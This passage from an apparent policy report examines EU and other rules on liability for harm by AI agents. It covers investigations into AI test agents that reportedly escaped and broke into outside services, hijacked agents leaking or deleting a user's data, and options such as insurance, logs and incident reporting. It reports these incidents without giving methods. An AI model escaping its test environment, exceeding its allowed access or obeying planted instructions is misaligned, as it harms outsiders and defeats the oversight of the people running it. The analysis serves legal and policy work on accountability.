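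Each company has now answered two rounds of questions, according to *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026). The second round covered how many incidents had occurred, how many had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. The Commission would not publish the number of incidents.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027. As of 6 December, the European Commission had not found that OpenAI or Anthropic broke the AI Act. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

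The main dispute is about an exemption for research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues that the exemption clearly covers these incidents. Bot Mutiny quotes him as calling it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one a company has put into service. An unnamed Commission official replies that the Act becomes enforceable once an escaped model affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

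The Commission's second argument, which does not depend on the escape, is that developers of advanced models must manage serious risks throughout a model's life, starting with its first large training run (quoted in Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The Act's wording gives this some support, since it requires these developers to address risks from development as well as from sale and use. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also argues that the Act may apply to models a company never releases.

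Scannell's reading fits OpenAI's internal prototype better than GPT-5.6 Sol, a model on public sale that also took part in the break-in. The Commission's enforcement powers also began on 2 August, after the Hugging Face incident, so OpenAI could argue that it can't be fined for that conduct even if the Act covered it.

The Commission can also restrict or recall a model, but a recall would have little effect on a prototype that was never on sale. Even a large fine would not compensate a victim. The Commission proposed separate rules on civil liability for AI in 2022, then withdrew them in 2025.

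### What changes on 9 December 2026?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems that run in the cloud, as a product. A person harmed by a defective agent doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and the manufacturer can't use its terms of service to exclude liability. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a business.

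Victims will also find it easier to prove a claim. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes this too difficult to prove and the victim has shown that it is likely.

These rules fit hijacked agents fairly well. A manufacturer can't reduce what it owes a victim just because an attacker exploited a weakness in its product. It may have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect when the product went on sale, but that would be hard to argue for a weakness as well known as prompt injection.

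However, the directive covers only some kinds of damage.

| What the agent does | Is the damage covered? |
|---|---|
| Turns off the heating in the friend's flat, so the pipes burst | Yes, as damage to property |
| Permanently deletes the friend's private photos | Yes, as loss of data |
| Leaks the passport scan, which costs the friend 3,000 euros | Probably not, because the loss is only financial |
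| Breaks into a company's servers | No, because companies can't claim |

Most documented harm from agents so far resembles the last two rows. The friend whose passport scan was leaked may have a stronger claim under EU data protection law, which lets people claim compensation from a company that mishandled their personal data.

The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. People generally can't sue a private company under an EU directive alone, so victims in a country that misses the deadline may have to wait for national legislation.

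The old rules will still apply to an agent already on sale, such as a dot bought in October. A major update can count as a new product, but it is unclear whether replacing the model inside an agent would qualify. With experimental agents, a manufacturer can argue that the product left its control against the company's will. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher quoted by Soares, asks whether that argument should be enough, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent the escape.

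### Binding duties and official advice

Much of what governments have published about agents is advice.

| Measure | Who it applies to | What it requires or recommends | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 316 | Defendants in California | Not blaming the AI's autonomy | Yes |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most advanced models | Developers | Assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | Yes |
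| Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers and some sellers | Compensate people for damage from defects | Yes, through national law |
| EU code of practice for AI models | Developers that sign it | Reassess risks after serious incidents, add safeguards | No, but it helps to show compliance with the AI Act |
| Joint guidance from six cybersecurity agencies | Mainly deployers | Start with low-risk tasks, limit access, monitor agents | No |
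| NIST's work on agent standards | Developers and standards bodies | Develop common standards for security and identity | No |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Deployers | Limit risks in advance, make named people accountable | No |

The six agencies, from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, published their guidance in May 2026. They advise organisations to introduce agents gradually and not to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. A travel company that followed this advice might let its agent search for hotels for several months before connecting it to customers' inboxes.

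NIST, the American standards agency, began an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. Under Singapore's framework, published a month earlier, organisations should decide which actions need a person's approval and check that the people who approve them are paying attention. They should also tell users what an agent can do and what remains the user's responsibility.

Advice can still affect a lawsuit, because a court deciding whether a deployer took reasonable care may look at what official guidance recommended at the time. A company that gave its agent unrestricted access to customers' email would find that harder to defend now than before May.

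### Who should pay for harm to outsiders?

Under strict liability, developers would pay for harm their agents cause even if they took reasonable care. This would help the friend, who can't investigate how a model works, and would give the developer a reason to make it safer. The strongest objection is that developers would pay for other people's carelessness, for example when a travel company turns off the check on outgoing mail. The developer could pay the friend first and then recover a share from the travel company, but that works less well if the travel company has no money. Strict liability could also drive small developers out of business, so a law might apply it only to large ones.

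Legal duties for deployers would place responsibility on the companies that decide what an agent can access. But a small hotel, for example, can't test a model against skilled attackers, and might respond by filling in forms without making anyone safer. Lawmakers could limit its duties to things it controls, such as which accounts the agent can reach, which actions need approval and whom outsiders can contact when something goes wrong.

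Compulsory insurance would ensure there is money to compensate victims even if the responsible company is small. Insurers would struggle to price it, because they have little data on losses and one flaw could affect many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 agents, each with a 1% chance a year of causing a 3,000-euro loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, costing 300,000 euros, and would rarely see more than 130. If all the agents share a model and fail together, the insurer would pay nothing in most years and 30 million euros in a bad one. The average cost is the same, but a small insurer might not survive the bad year. Governments could cap what insurers pay and cover losses above the cap, though taxpayers would then bear part of the risk.

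Mandatory logs would help victims prove what happened, but attackers could steal the private information in them. A log could record each action, when it happened and where the instruction came from, without keeping every email in full. Investigators might sometimes need the planted text itself, so developers could keep suspicious content for a limited time and release it only under a court order.

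Incident reports would reveal problems that individual victims can't see, but existing reporting duties have gaps. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that EU law required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in but might not cover future incidents. Companies also don't always comply. According to Soares, OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing code.

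Companies may also fear that honest reports will be used as evidence against them, as reports of the 80 losses of control were in California's complaint. Aviation regulators reduce this problem by offering some protection to people who report mistakes promptly. AI regulators could do the same for companies that report incidents, and penalise those that hide them. Victims should still be able to claim compensation, and the reports should reach the people affected. Under such a system, the German wiki's volunteers could have learned in June whose agents were filling their site.
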